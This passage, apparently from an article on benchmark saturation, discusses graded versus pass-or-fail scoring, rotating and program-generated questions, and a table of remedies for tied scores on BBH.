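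The effect on the overall ranking was small. Pass-or-fail scores distinguished three of the six pairs of models, and the measured quantities distinguished four. The extra pair was no longer clearly different when the researchers compared only passing runs. Three attempts per task were enough to reveal large differences on individual tasks but not to establish the overall ranking.

### Where graded scores don't help

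Many tasks have no quantity to grade. Dong and colleagues found a quantity to grade in 18 of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks, but in none of the 30 tasks they sampled from SWE-bench Verified or the 30 from OSWorld-Verified, a test of computer use. A repair to a login page either works or doesn't, and there may be no sensible way to score how well it works. Graded scoring therefore can't fix saturation in SWE-bench Verified, the best-known example of it.

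Rescoring can also make a good test worse. On MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, pass-or-fail scoring separated the top ten agents into four tiers, while graded scoring separated them into only three. Agents still failed many of the tasks, so pass-or-fail results were informative, and a few extreme results added noise to the graded score.

The choice of average can matter just as much. SWE-fficiency's official score is a harmonic mean, which lets failed tasks dominate, and it put all seven models in one tier. Scoring the same runs as pass or fail separated the models into four tiers. BBEH's headline score is also a harmonic mean, so its makers should check whether models also tie on the micro average before concluding that the questions no longer separate them.

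Stricter scoring is another option. *ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026) has agents build 17 web products through 241 successive feature requests, and a build passes only if the finished product passes every check. The three strongest models pass up to 98% of individual checks, but at most 65% of their builds pass.

The strict score is useful because a customer needs the whole product to work, but it doesn't necessarily separate models more reliably. If a tester grouped BBH's questions in fours and required all four answers to be right, scores of 98% and 99.5% would become about 92% and 98%, as in the earlier calculation for four-step questions. The gap would almost quadruple, but so would the margin of error, partly because there would be a quarter as many results.

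### Replacing questions on a schedule

LiveBench's makers regularly replace some of its questions and take many from recent material, such as new mathematics competitions. A model that finished training before a question appeared can't have memorized it. This works well against contamination, but models can still improve at the same kinds of questions. LiveBench's top five models were nearly tied despite the updates.

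Replacing questions also makes scores from different dates harder to compare, so the makers have to link each new set to the last one through anchor models or shared questions.

Suppose each monthly update replaces a sixth of the questions. Neighboring months share most of their questions, but after six updates none of the original questions are left. If linking each month to the next adds an independent error of one point, the error after six months is √6, or about 2.4 points. Rerunning the original models after six months would avoid most of this accumulated error.

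New questions can introduce new faults. OpenAI traces many of SWE-Bench Pro's problems to the way its tasks were collected automatically from the records of software projects, where programmers had written each set of tests for one particular change. Collecting tasks from recent repairs every month in the same way would reduce contamination but probably repeat those faults. With five reviewers per task, as in OpenAI's audit, 100 new tasks a month would require 500 reviews.

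### Generating questions with a program

A program can produce new questions whenever a tester needs them. Dong and colleagues cite NPPC, which generates problems whose solutions are easy to check but may be hard to find. BBH's ball-swapping task would also work well with generated questions.

Scores on questions generated by a program are easier to compare over time than scores on a changing collection of questions. If the program and its settings stay the same, new questions have the same average difficulty as old ones, apart from chance. Giving every model the same questions removes most of this chance variation. The program's version and settings should appear next to the score, since a small change in wording could affect the results.

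The tester can also increase the difficulty without designing a new benchmark. They could report how many swaps it takes for accuracy to fall to 50%, instead of reporting accuracy on seven swaps. This score has no fixed ceiling. By the earlier formula for independent errors, a model that gets 99.9% of swaps right would reach about 700 swaps, and one that gets 99.99% right would reach about 7,000. Both would score over 99% on the original task.

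Generating questions with a program doesn't stop developers from training on similar ones, as probably happened with ARC-AGI's puzzles. An agent with a code tool could also write a short program to track any number of swaps in a shuffled-objects question. And a program can't easily generate questions about sarcasm or humor with reliable answers, so a fully generated benchmark would leave out much of what BBH covers.

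### Choosing a remedy, and what to do with BBH

The same benchmark may have several of these problems at once, and BBH does.

| Cause of the tie | How to check | Remedy | For BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer keys or faulty tests | Review failures and a sample of passes | Correct them and regrade saved outputs | Check algorithmic answers with programs and disputed language answers with experts |
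| Models remember the questions | Compare scores on new questions of equal difficulty | Renew the questions | Generate new algorithmic questions and write new language ones |
| Too few tasks or runs | Look for wide margins of error | Add tasks or repeat the runs | Unnecessary for most comparisons, with 6,511 questions |
| The score ignores a measured quantity | See whether passing runs differ in speed or quality | Use graded scores | Doesn't apply |
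| Models can do nearly all the tasks | See whether scores stay high on corrected, new questions | Replace the tasks with harder ones | Use BBEH or longer generated questions |
| Equally accurate agents differ in cost or reliability | Repeat the runs and record the cost | Keep the benchmark and report more | Count how often a model gets each question right |

The answer key should be checked first, because errors in it affect every other check. Anyone who saved the models' answers could regrade BBH with little work.

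Graded scoring can't help with BBH's ceiling, because a correct answer, such as "yellow" for the ball question, can't be improved on. A tester could give partial credit on a few tasks, such as sorting a list of words, but this would mostly help compare weaker models that still make many mistakes.

Evaluations of leading models should drop the headline BBH score. The language tasks need harder replacements, which BBEH provides, although its sarcasm and causal questions need their own audit. For the algorithmic tasks, a generator that produces problems of adjustable length is probably better than another fixed set, because the next generation of models won't make it obsolete as quickly.

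BBH is still worth keeping for small models and for testing, with little compute, whether retraining has damaged a model's reasoning. If leading models also tie near the top of BBEH, its makers should go through the same checks before writing a third version.
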